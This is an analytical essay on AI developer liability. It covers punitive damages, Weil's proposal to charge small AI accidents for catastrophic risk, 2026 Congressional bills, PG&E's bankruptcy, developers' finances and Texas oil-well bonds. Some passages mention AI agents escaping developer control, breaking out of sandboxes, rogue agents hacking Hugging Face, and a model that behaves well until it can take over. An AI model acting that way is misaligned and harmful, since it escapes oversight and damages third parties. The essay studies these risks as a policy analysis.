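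### How much should Exxon have paid?

Economists usually start from the chance that a company will get away with what it did. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages "if, and only if" the company had a significant chance of escaping liability. Their multiplier follows from the H/q rule, which charges a company H/q for a loss of H if courts hold it liable with probability q. The victim's own compensation accounts for H of this, which leaves punitive damages of

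H/q − H = H × (1 − q)/q

A company that is always caught should pay no punitive damages. One caught half the time should pay punitive damages equal to the loss, and one caught a tenth of the time should pay nine times the loss.

Exxon could not have hidden a grounded tanker leaking 11 million gallons of oil, and Hazelwood reported the accident to the Coast Guard himself. If Exxon had a 95% chance of being held liable, the formula gives punitive damages of about 5% of the loss, or $27 million. For each actual award, the table shows the chance of being held liable that would make the award correct under the formula.

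| Award | Ratio to the $507.5 million loss | Chance of liability that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Jury, $5 billion | 9.9 to 1 | 9% |
| Appeals court, $2.5 billion | 4.9 to 1 | 17% |
| Supreme Court, $507.5 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |

On this theory even the Supreme Court's award was far too high. The jury's award would have given a shipping company reason to spend almost $11 to prevent $1 of such losses, and customers would eventually have paid for the waste.

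The multiplier corrects for accidents that nobody pays for. Exxon probably let Hazelwood sail many times before the spill, but those voyages don't justify a larger penalty, because they did no damage. If the company pays in full for every spill, its average payment per voyage already equals the average harm, including the harm it risked on voyages that ended safely.

A better argument for a larger award is that $507.5 million may have understated the harm. Courts are bad at putting a price on the loss of a way of life, and some people who lost money had no valid claim. That would justify higher compensation, or punitive damages as a rough substitute for it, but it gives no reason to choose a one-to-one ratio.

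AI developers may find it much easier than oil companies to escape liability. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn that an AI agent took part, let alone which company built it. Even if the hospital learns both, it has to prove what happened using evidence that the developer holds. If victims succeed one time in ten, the formula gives a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of nine to one, which is about as much as *State Farm* allows. If they succeed one time in 100, the ratio is 99 to 1, which courts are unlikely to approve.

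A maximum ratio of r to 1 is high enough to make the developer pay for all the harm only if q, the chance of liability, is at least 1/(1 + r). That minimum is 50% for a one-to-one limit and 10% for a nine-to-one limit.

A lower cap can still make a particular precaution worthwhile. The developer in the running example takes its $20 million precaution if it has at least a 40% chance of paying the $50 billion. Punitive damages lower that threshold to 20% at a one-to-one ratio and to 4% at nine to one. But this assumes that the developer can pay $100 billion in the first case and $500 billion in the second. For harms on that scale, the developer's assets will usually run out long before the constitutional limit matters.

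Courts do not use the formula. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, concludes that the Supreme Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages and increasingly treats them as retribution. State legislatures and courts still have some freedom to make deterrence their purpose, and a state that did so explicitly would give its judges a better reason to approve high ratios for hidden harms.

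There is also little evidence that punitive damages deter. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared accident rates, chemical spills, medical injuries and other measures in states with and without them, and found no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only a handful of states lack punitive damages and a chemical company that sells across the country can still face them in other states. But the result fits the Supreme Court's complaint about unpredictability. Pulp mills responded to ordinary fines that they could see regulators imposing on their neighbors. Managers have much less to respond to when punitive awards are rare and nobody can foresee their size.

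### Charging small accidents for large ones

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different use for punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil is concerned about harm so large that no developer or insurer could pay for it. A lawsuit after such a catastrophe would come too late, so Weil wants courts to collect some of the money earlier, by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that the developer can pay for. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes the proposal as assigning punitive damages to harms that are "correlated" with uninsurable risks.

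Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $100 million of damage. Experts estimate that one catastrophe costing $1 trillion will occur for every 1,000 accidents of this kind. Each accident therefore represents $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm ($1 trillion divided by 1,000), which the court adds to the damages the developer must pay. Over 1,000 accidents, developers would pay $100 billion for the damage they did and $1 trillion for the catastrophe, which equals the total expected harm.

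Weil's extra charge would cover a harm that has not happened and that the developer could not pay for if it did, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes up for harms that already happened and went unpaid. Weil's charge would apply even if the developer had no chance of escaping liability for the small accident.

Weil's rule could have a large effect on a developer with $10 billion in assets. Without the rule, this judgment-proof developer treats a $1 trillion catastrophe as a $10 billion one. Spread over 1,000 accidents, the catastrophe adds only $10 million to the developer's average cost per accident. Weil's rule adds $1 billion per accident, which the developer can afford.

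Suppose this developer has one such accident a year and could halve the number of accidents by spending $200 million a year on better containment. If this also halves the risk of catastrophe, the containment prevents $550 million of expected harm a year and is well worth buying. The next table shows whether the developer would buy it, leaving out the small effect of its own exposure to the catastrophe.

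| Punitive damages per accident | Ratio to the loss | What the developer saves a year | Does it spend the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | $50 million | No |
| $100 million | 1 to 1 | $100 million | No |
| $900 million | 9 to 1 | $500 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | 10 to 1 | $550 million | Yes |

Cutting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages from 10:1 to 9:1 would barely affect the proposal, but cutting it to 1:1 would make the proposal useless. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether courts would apply *State Farm*'s general limit or its stricter remark about substantial losses.

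The ratio is also an odd test because Weil's extra charge depends on the danger an accident reveals, not the damage it does. If the same escape had cost its victims only $1 million, the right charge would still be $1 billion, and the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. A ratio limits the award most when an accident does hardly any damage, and such accidents may be the most useful warnings.

Weil's method works only if accidents a developer can pay for are much more common than catastrophes. If there were one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 50 accidents, the charge would be $20 billion per accident, and the $10 billion developer would again be judgment-proof. Valuing eight billion lives at the transportation regulators' $13 million each puts the harm of human extinction at about $100 quadrillion, so an accident that carried even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would draw a charge of about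 $100 billion. The method also cannot work if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, because there is no earlier accident to charge for.

### Would courts accept it, and would developers respond?

Trout's first objection is legal. He calls Weil's use of punitive damages unprecedented, doubts that it would satisfy due process, and thinks it would require a major change across all of tort law.

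He has good grounds for the doubt, but the biggest obstacle is probably the limit on whose injuries punitive damages can punish, rather than the ratio. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), where a smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use such damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A jury may consider the risk to others when it judges how badly the company behaved. It may also consider harm that could have happened but didn't, although the Court said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

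Weil's article discusses the due process problem, and its main answer to the doctrinal objection is legislation. It calls for legislatures to make punitive damages available even when the developer was not reckless, because the damages are meant to charge for risk rather than to condemn anyone. A statute would answer the complaint that courts would be rewriting tort law on their own. It can't override the Constitution, but judges might be more willing to accept a charge that a legislature had debated and explained than a number chosen by a jury.

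A legislature could also have the state collect the same charge as a fine. This would avoid the rule about punishing injuries to strangers, since a fine is punishment for a public wrong, though the constitutional limit on excessive fines would still apply. It would also avoid giving $1 billion to a plaintiff who lost $100 million. But private victims would have less reason to sue, and the state would have to find more of the accidents itself.

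Trout also expects courts to estimate the link between small accidents and catastrophes inconsistently and without using all the available information, which is the most serious of the objections. In the example, an estimate of one catastrophe per 1,000 accidents produces a $1 billion charge. A jury that believed one in 100 would impose $10 billion, and one that believed one in 10,000 would impose $100 million. There is no record of AI catastrophes that could show which jury was right. The jury awards that troubled the Supreme Court in *Exxon* varied widely even though they concerned events that had already happened.

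Any attempt to charge developers for uninsurable risks, not just Weil's, faces this difficulty, because it needs some estimate of how likely those risks are. Trout's alternative, a government insurance scheme, relies on surveys of experts. Trout argues, probably rightly, that experts answering regular surveys would estimate the risks better than juries. A legislature that liked Weil's idea could take the estimate away from juries and publish a schedule of charges for different types of accident. That would make the penalty predictable, but any error in the schedule would affect every developer until somebody updated it.

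Trout also raises the problem of finding accidents that predict catastrophes. An agent breaking out of a sandbox seems relevant to the danger of losing control of a more capable system, but a chatbot giving bad medical advice probably isn't. Even if the accident is well chosen, the developer may find a cheap way to prevent it without reducing the larger danger. It could, for instance, block its test agents from reaching companies that are likely to sue. In the example, a $200 million fix of this kind would save the developer $550 million a year in damages while preventing only $50 million of expected harm.

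Trout's remaining objection is that punitive damages are an indirect and noisy signal, so developers might prefer to spend on lawyers rather than safeguards. With $1.1 billion at stake in each accident, reducing the chance of losing in court by ten percentage points is worth $110 million, enough to pay for a very good legal team. A developer can also use the same lawyers in every case, whereas it may need new safeguards for each model.

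Weil's broader case for liability is based on developers' knowledge of their own systems. But liability can use that knowledge only if developers believe that the damages they would pay depend on how dangerous their systems are. They would have little reason to believe this after a few awards as erratic as those in the studies the Supreme Court cited.

The proposal is most convincing for medium-sized disasters. These would cost more than the developer could pay, but experts can estimate the cost in dollars, and there are smaller failures that resemble them. A large cyberattack by escaped agents might qualify. An engineered pandemic is a harder case, because there may be few small incidents to learn from and no agreement about what they show.

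### Liability bills in Congress

The bills that members of Congress proposed in the fall of 2026 address the more basic question of whether victims of an AI agent can sue its developer at all. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would have treated AI systems as products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. Supporters argued that the bill would give companies a reason to prioritize safety without stopping innovation.

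The Hugging Face attack shifted attention to agents that harm outsiders. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the supporting argument that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

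On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. One such third party is Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. Studies of polluters found that companies lose little reputation when they harm third parties, so a right for third parties to sue would add a penalty where reputation provides little.

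The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act has a similar target. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill in November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the bill would hold developers liable for "unintended actions" their models take against third parties. They call this regime ambitious but do not specify whether victims would have to prove fault or could recover punitive damages.

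The phrase "unintended actions" suggests that a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it never wanted its model to attack anyone, but it leaves open whether careful developers would be liable too. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, while under negligence it would also have to show that OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring fell below a reasonable standard.

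Making lawsuits easier to win would reduce the need for punitive damages. If a new law raised a victim's chance of success from 25% to 50%, the correct ratio of punitive to compensatory damages under Polinsky and Shavell's formula would fall from 3:1 to 1:1, which even the maritime rule allows. Congress could therefore do more for deterrence by making claims easier to prove than by authorizing awards that courts may later cut. If Congress left punitive damages to existing state law, plaintiffs in most states would still have to show recklessness or something close to it, and a victim in Nebraska could not receive them at all.

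Supporters of the SAFE AI Act mostly defend the bill as a whole, of which liability is only one part. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. The bill would also create civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a very long time in AI development. They also caution that having one Republican sponsor does not guarantee that the bill will pass.

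Ordinary damages under either draft would probably be small for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the attack did limited financial harm. Without something like Weil's extra charge, OpenAI would pay for the damage its agents caused but not for the possibility that the next escape would be much worse.

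## Pacific Gas and Electric and harms larger than a company's assets

Making AI developers easier to sue helps victims only if the developers can pay. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 16 million people in northern and central California. Its equipment caused a pipeline explosion in 2010 and a series of wildfires in 2017 and 2018. The company paid two criminal fines of about $3 million each and filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims of around $30 billion that it could not pay.

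### San Bruno and the $562 million fine

On September 9, 2010, a badly welded PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. State regulators and federal prosecutors both pursued cases against the company, with very different results.

Judges at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E's prices and safety, found thousands of violations. Many had lasted for years, so counting each day separately gave about 18 million. Even at the legal minimum of $500 a day, the fine would have been about $9 billion. Consultants for the commission's staff estimated that PG&E could raise about $2.25 billion from investors. In 2015 the commission imposed penalties totaling $1.6 billion, which included $850 million of spending on gas safety, $400 million in refunds to customers and a $300 million fine. In practice, the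 penalty was limited by what PG&E could afford rather than by the number of violations.

The federal criminal case had a much lower limit. The pipeline safety and obstruction laws capped the fine at $500,000 per count, so a conviction on all 12 counts would have cost PG&E at most $6 million. Prosecutors therefore used the Alternative Fines Act, which allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost. Courthouse News reported that they estimated PG&E had gained $281 million by defying the safety rules, which would have allowed a fine of up to $562 million.

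In August 2016, while the jury was deliberating, prosecutors dropped the larger fine. Neither they nor the judge, Thelton Henderson, explained why, according to CapRadio's *Feds Hand PG&E A Legal Victory In Criminal Trial* (2016). They probably dropped it because the gain was hard to prove. The act rules out this kind of fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. For that reason, Henderson had already rejected a fine based on the victims' losses. Bracewell's *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E*, a law firm's note on the case, links the prosecutors' decision to a PG&E motion questioning whether the second stage of the trial should go ahead. In that stage, the same jurors would have had to calculate how much the company had saved.

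Prosecutors may also have worried about the verdict. Robert Weisberg, a law professor at Stanford, suggested in comments published by Stanford Law School that they might be "inducing a jury compromise", in which jurors would convict more readily if the punishment was smaller. The jury convicted PG&E on six counts. In January 2017 Henderson fined it $3 million, the legal maximum, according to KQED. He also put the company on probation for five years under an outside monitor.

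The federal criminal fine was too small to be a serious deterrent. It was about 1% of what PG&E had allegedly saved, so a company that was certain to be caught would still have come out $278 million ahead. A $562 million fine would have removed the gain if PG&E had at least an even chance of having to pay it. The state's $1.6 billion penalty would have removed it even if that chance was only about one in six, which made it a serious deterrent, at least on paper.

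Like the pipeline law, California's SB 53 caps fines at a fixed amount, but it has no alternative fine based on the developer's gain. Adding one would help, though the San Bruno case suggests that it should use a simple formula. A percentage of revenue, as in the European Union's AI Act, is a cruder measure of gain but much easier to prove.

### The Camp Fire and bankruptcy

On November 8, 2018, while PG&E was still on probation, a worn hook on one of its transmission towers broke and dropped a live power line. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire.

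The court fined PG&E about $3.5 million, the legal maximum. California allowed a fine of $10,000 for each manslaughter count, and surcharges roughly quadrupled that. PG&E paid about $41,000 per death, compared with $375,000 per death in the federal San Bruno case and the $13 million that American transportation regulators would spend to prevent one death. The fine per death was lower for the deadlier disaster because the two laws set their caps differently.

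Civil claims were a far bigger threat. California courts make utilities pay for property that their equipment damages, even if the utility was careful. The fires of 2017 and 2018 led to claims of around $30 billion, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It listed assets of $71 billion and debts of $52 billion, using figures from before the Camp Fire. That left roughly $20 billion, mostly in power lines, pipes and plants that it needed to deliver electricity and gas.

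PG&E settled the claims for $25.5 billion. Insurers that had paid for burned homes, along with investors who had bought some of the insurers' claims, received $11 billion in cash. Local governments received $1 billion. The fire victims' share was $13.5 billion, but half of it was in PG&E stock.

The stock gave a trust for the victims about 22% of PG&E, making the trust its largest shareholder. For years, compensation for people who had lost their homes in 2018 therefore depended partly on PG&E making profits and not starting another fire. The trust's shares were supposed to be worth $6.75 billion, but their market value was a little over $4 billion when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020. The price later recovered, and by 2024 the trust had paid about 70% of the value of approved claims.

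Fining PG&E further would have hurt the wildfire victims. In 2020 the state commission imposed a $200 million fine over the wildfires, then permanently suspended it because of the company's bankruptcy and its obligations to victims. When an insolvent company pays a fine, less money is left for its creditors, including victims. A fine on an AI developer after a catastrophe would raise the same problem, so the law should require that victims be paid before the state.

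Customers also paid. In 2019 California created a $21 billion fund to cover future wildfire claims, so that another large fire would not bankrupt a utility. Shareholders of the state's three big private electric companies provide half, and customers provide the rest through a charge of about $2.50 a month on a typical household bill. In 2025, after a fire near Los Angeles threatened to drain the fund, the legislature approved another $18 billion on similar terms.

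The fund pays victims more reliably than a bankruptcy court would, but it weakens deterrence. Unless a utility showed conscious or willful disregard for safety, it has to repay the fund for imprudent conduct only up to a limit, which for PG&E is a few billion dollars. The legislature in effect replaced the limit set by PG&E's assets with a lower one set by law. It tried to make up for this by regulating utilities directly, requiring them to hold a safety certificate and to spend $5 billion on fire prevention without earning their usual profit on it.

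### Did the earlier penalties change PG&E's spending?

The penalties changed PG&E's spending on gas. After the San Bruno pipeline explosion, the company tested or replaced hundreds of miles of pipeline and installed valves that it could shut remotely. Regulators ordered much of this work, and the $1.6 billion penalty paid for some of it. Even so, the state later accused PG&E of falsifying records about marking buried gas pipes between 2012 and 2017, while it was under investigation, under indictment or serving its sentence for the explosion.

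PG&E does not seem to have applied the lesson to its electric business. The line that started the Camp Fire was almost a century old, and state investigators found that nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001. The $850 million that the commission had earmarked for safety was for gas pipelines. A regulator that punishes a failure by ordering repairs will tend to fix that failure, but the next disaster may have a different cause. This problem is larger with AI developers, because their next serious accident may involve an ability that no earlier model had.

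Probation did no better. When it ended in January 2022, William Alsup, the judge who had taken over the case, wrote that PG&E remained "a continuing menace to California". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires and killed 113 people while on probation.

Spending on fire prevention rose sharply only after the bankruptcy. PG&E began burying power lines and introduced settings that cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line. The company reported that these settings reduced fires on the lines they covered by about two-thirds in 2022. The bankruptcy and new state rules came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to these changes.

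PG&E was more likely careless because it underestimated the danger, as BP did with its well, than because it could not pay for a large fire. Before the 2017 fires, investors valued the company at more than $35 billion, so its shareholders had about as much to lose as the fires eventually cost. Under the judgment-proof model, a company in that position should take nearly the right amount of care. Inspecting an old tower is also cheap. A larger potential penalty would not have corrected PG&E's underestimate of the danger.

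### Do companies with less to lose take less care?

Better evidence comes from comparing many companies. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied dangers that take decades to show up, such as workplace exposure to substances that cause cancer. American courts greatly expanded liability for such harm in the 1970s. When workers fell ill, a big company would probably still exist to be sued, while a small one might have closed or have few assets to take. If companies respond to this difference, dangerous work should move to small firms.

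Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries between 1967 and 1980 and found that the number of small companies grew more where workers faced greater hazards. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%. That effect is startlingly large and deserves some suspicion, because small firms were also better placed to avoid unions and safety inspectors, and hazardous industries may have been changing for other reasons. The study also counted companies without measuring how carefully they worked. It is decent evidence that businesses restructure to protect assets from lawsuits, but weaker evidence that more workers got sick as a result.

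Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured behavior more directly in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). They used a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution by a company it owns. Before the ruling, courts in some parts of the country held parents liable fairly readily, while others already protected them. The Court adopted a narrow rule nationwide, which reduced parents' potential liability in the first group of regions and changed little elsewhere.

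Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups before and after the decision. Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. The plants did not seem to be producing more, but they invested less in controlling pollution. The effect was stronger where a subsidiary was closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof model predicts.

This design is stronger because a company could hardly have chosen its region in anticipation of the ruling. But the plants reported their own emissions, and the study concerns routine pollution, which managers can see and adjust. The effect looks small, but the legal change was also small, since subsidiaries still had to pay for their own pollution and parents had lost only one of several reasons to care about it. A parent shielded from a trillion-dollar claim would have much more to gain, but there are too few disasters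 of that size to study whether it would respond in proportion.

Together, the two papers suggest a way for AI developers to avoid strict liability. A developer could have a small contractor or a thinly funded subsidiary run its most dangerous tests. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from fines, which makes this slightly more attractive, although the law includes affiliated companies' revenue when measuring a developer's size. The obvious response is to hold the company that commissions the work liable along with the one that does it.

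### What AI developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought that a liability of this size would probably bankrupt the smaller startups, and was unsure about OpenAI. Trout considered Anthropic the startup most likely to save itself by raising more money. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and had annualized revenue of about $2 billion.

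Those figures are badly out of date. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), an analysis of its pre-IPO filing. Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash, according to Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell too.

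But Anthropic has promised to spend much more money than it has. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them, or $441 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion and cash at $131 billion.

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from press reports. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss for that quarter at $10.9 billion. The company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). Investors nonetheless valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, according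 to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

Google's parent, Alphabet, by contrast, had more than $400 billion in revenue and over $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. The table compares the three companies with harms of different sizes.

| Harm | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Less than a day's revenue | Under six days' revenue | About nine days' revenue |
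| $50 billion | Less than half a year's profit | 41% of its mid-2026 cash | More than this year's cash burn |
| $1 trillion | About two and a half years' revenue | Eight times its mid-2026 cash | 80% of its valuation |

All three could pay for a $1 billion harm, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage. Ordinary damages could therefore work well at that level if victims can win in court.

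Alphabet could pay for the $50 billion harm in the running example out of profits, and Anthropic could pay out of savings. OpenAI would probably need its investors to put in another $50 billion on top of what it already needs to keep operating. They might agree, because they have been generous so far, or they might stop funding the company.

None of the three could pay $1 trillion outright, and insurance wouldn't cover the shortfall. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is reasonable, since Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure.

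### Why market value disappears when it is needed

Anthropic might not be able to cover a $1 trillion harm by selling new shares, even though its shares were worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. A company's market value is an estimate of its future profits after it pays its debts, and a catastrophe would reduce those profits and add to those debts.

The debt directly reduces the value of the shares. PG&E was worth about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire and about $4 billion when it announced its plan to file for bankruptcy two months later. The fall roughly matched what investors expected it to owe. Its business was mostly intact, because customers still needed electricity and had nowhere else to buy it. PG&E could therefore borrow, issue stock and eventually pay most of the claims.

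An AI laboratory would probably also lose much of its business. Customers can quickly switch to a competitor's model, and a government might order the dangerous model offline. Trout notes that the assets of AI startups are largely software, brands and skilled employees, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Creditors who could seize a utility's power lines could not force a laboratory's researchers to keep working.

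To pay $1 trillion, Anthropic would need about $880 billion on top of its mid-2026 cash. New investors would provide that only if the business were still worth at least that much. Excluding cash, the business was worth about $1.6 trillion in November, so it would have to keep more than half its value through the disaster, which seems unlikely if its own model had caused the harm. Even without a disaster, Anthropic's value fell from $2.01 trillion to $1.75 trillion within its first day on the market, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That drop is five times the harm in the running example.

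If nobody would invest, victims would have to share the laboratory's cash with its other creditors. Suppose a laboratory with $122 billion in cash owed victims $200 billion, and its computing suppliers claimed the full $441 billion of their contracts. If all creditors had equal priority, each would get 19 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $38 billion. If the suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and so claimed only $100 billion, the victims would receive $81 billion. But a disaster that frightened people away from AI would make those computers harder to rent.

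An accident at one company could make the others poorer too. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI system could hurt its business even if its own models didn't cause it (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Any scheme that relies on AI companies to bail each other out has to allow for this.

A diversified parent such as Alphabet is a much better source of compensation than a stand-alone laboratory with the same market value, because most of its income comes from other businesses. After an accident with its Gemini models, people would still use Alphabet's search engine and watch videos, although probably fewer of them would. This advantage disappears if courts treat the laboratory as a separate company and do not hold the parent liable. A liability law for AI should therefore hold parent companies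 liable for harms caused by the laboratories they control, a rule that *Bestfoods* narrowed for pollution.

Deterrence depends on what a company's owners would lose, which may be much more than the victims would receive. If a disaster wiped out Anthropic, its shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion even if the victims got nothing. A precaution that removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of this would be worth $1.75 billion a year to them, far more than the $20 million it costs in the running example. By this measure, the leading laboratories have enough to lose that a failure to take cheap precautions would need another explanation, such as overconfidence or competition.

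That supports relying on liability, but only while the laboratory expects to do well. Suppose a struggling laboratory will be worth $100 billion if it releases its next model on time and nothing if it is late. Rushing the release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, which costs its owners $100 million on average and gains them $100 billion. They would rush even if the disaster cost the public $10 trillion. Companies that spend cash quickly and depend on the next round of investment are most likely to be in this position, and raising the damages they would owe would not change it.

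### When nobody is left to collect

Anthropic also says in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Damages are useless against human extinction because no court or victim would be left. The people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, and no law could make that reason stronger.

Having their own life at stake gives executives some reason to avoid a catastrophe, but it doesn't come close to making them internalize the risk. At the $13 million per life that transportation regulators use, a 1-in-10,000 chance of death costs one person $1,300, while the same chance of killing all eight billion people costs about $10 trillion. An executive who valued their own life at $1 billion would still count the personal cost as only $100,000, and a successful model could earn them thousands of times that. This comparison overstates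 how reckless an executive would be, because most people also care about their families and about strangers.

Fear of extinction has not stopped AI developers who take it seriously, either. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A common defense of working on AI despite such odds is that others would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. A developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless will think its own restraint would barely lower the risk, so even an enormous penalty for causing the disaster would give it little reason to hold back, though a rule that also bound its competitors might.

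Any payment meant to deter developers from risking extinction therefore has to come due while people are alive to collect it. Fines for skipped precautions meet that condition, as would Weil's proposed charge on smaller accidents. Trout argues that although nobody can insure against extinction, some lesser catastrophes have similar causes, so measures that prevent them should also reduce the existential risk. This is plausible for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, since better containment helps prevent both $1 billion of damage and something far worse. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because such a model might cause no lesser catastrophe first.

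## Texas oil wells and bonds posted in advance

If a legislature worries that companies won't be able to pay for harm they cause, it can require the money in advance. Texas requires oil well operators to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the operator forfeits if it fails to clean up. In 2001, the state extended this requirement to almost all operators. Thousands of small companies that could have abandoned their wells had to put up money first, and the results are among the best evidence on whether bonds work.

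### Who pays whom

When a well stops producing, the operator is supposed to plug it with cement so that oil, gas and salty water don't leak into the groundwater. The Hamilton Project (2023) explains that many don't because they earn their revenue at once, while the damage may appear years later, when the company may be gone. An operator whose last well has run dry can avoid the cost of plugging it by going bankrupt. The state eventually plugs these "orphan wells" with public money.

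The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, accepts cash, a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond. With a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay the commission up to a stated sum if the operator doesn't plug its wells. If the commission decides the operator has failed to plug a well, it plugs the well itself and claims the money. Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, points out that a bond pays out without proof of fault.

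Unlike an insurer, a surety can demand its money back from the operator. It loses only when the operator can't repay, so it looks closely at the operator's finances and record before setting a price. If a surety sees a 4% chance each year of having to pay out a full $50,000 bond and recovering nothing, it has to charge at least $2,000 a year. For an operator with a 0.5% chance, it can charge as little as $250. It may ask the weakest operators for collateral or turn them away.

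A bond influences even a company that would be bankrupt by the time cleanup costs came due. A judgment-proof operator ignores cleanup costs above the value of its assets, but it can't ignore a premium due this year, and the premium is highest for the companies most likely to abandon their wells. An operator that posts cash instead has a simpler reason to plug the well, because it then gets the cash back.

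### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas had required some bonds since 1991, but operators with good records could pay a small annual fee instead until the 2001 law ended that option. Operators could then post a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a "blanket" bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. These are small sums for a large oil company, but a fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year.

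The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its annual license, in a month the commission assigned. Some needed a bond in March and others not until the following February. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timetable as a natural experiment. Operators couldn't choose their month, and those with different months were similar in size, so differences between them as the rule was phased in were probably due to the bonds.

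The table gives the percentage of established operators that left the industry each year (March to February), using figures from the study's online appendix.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

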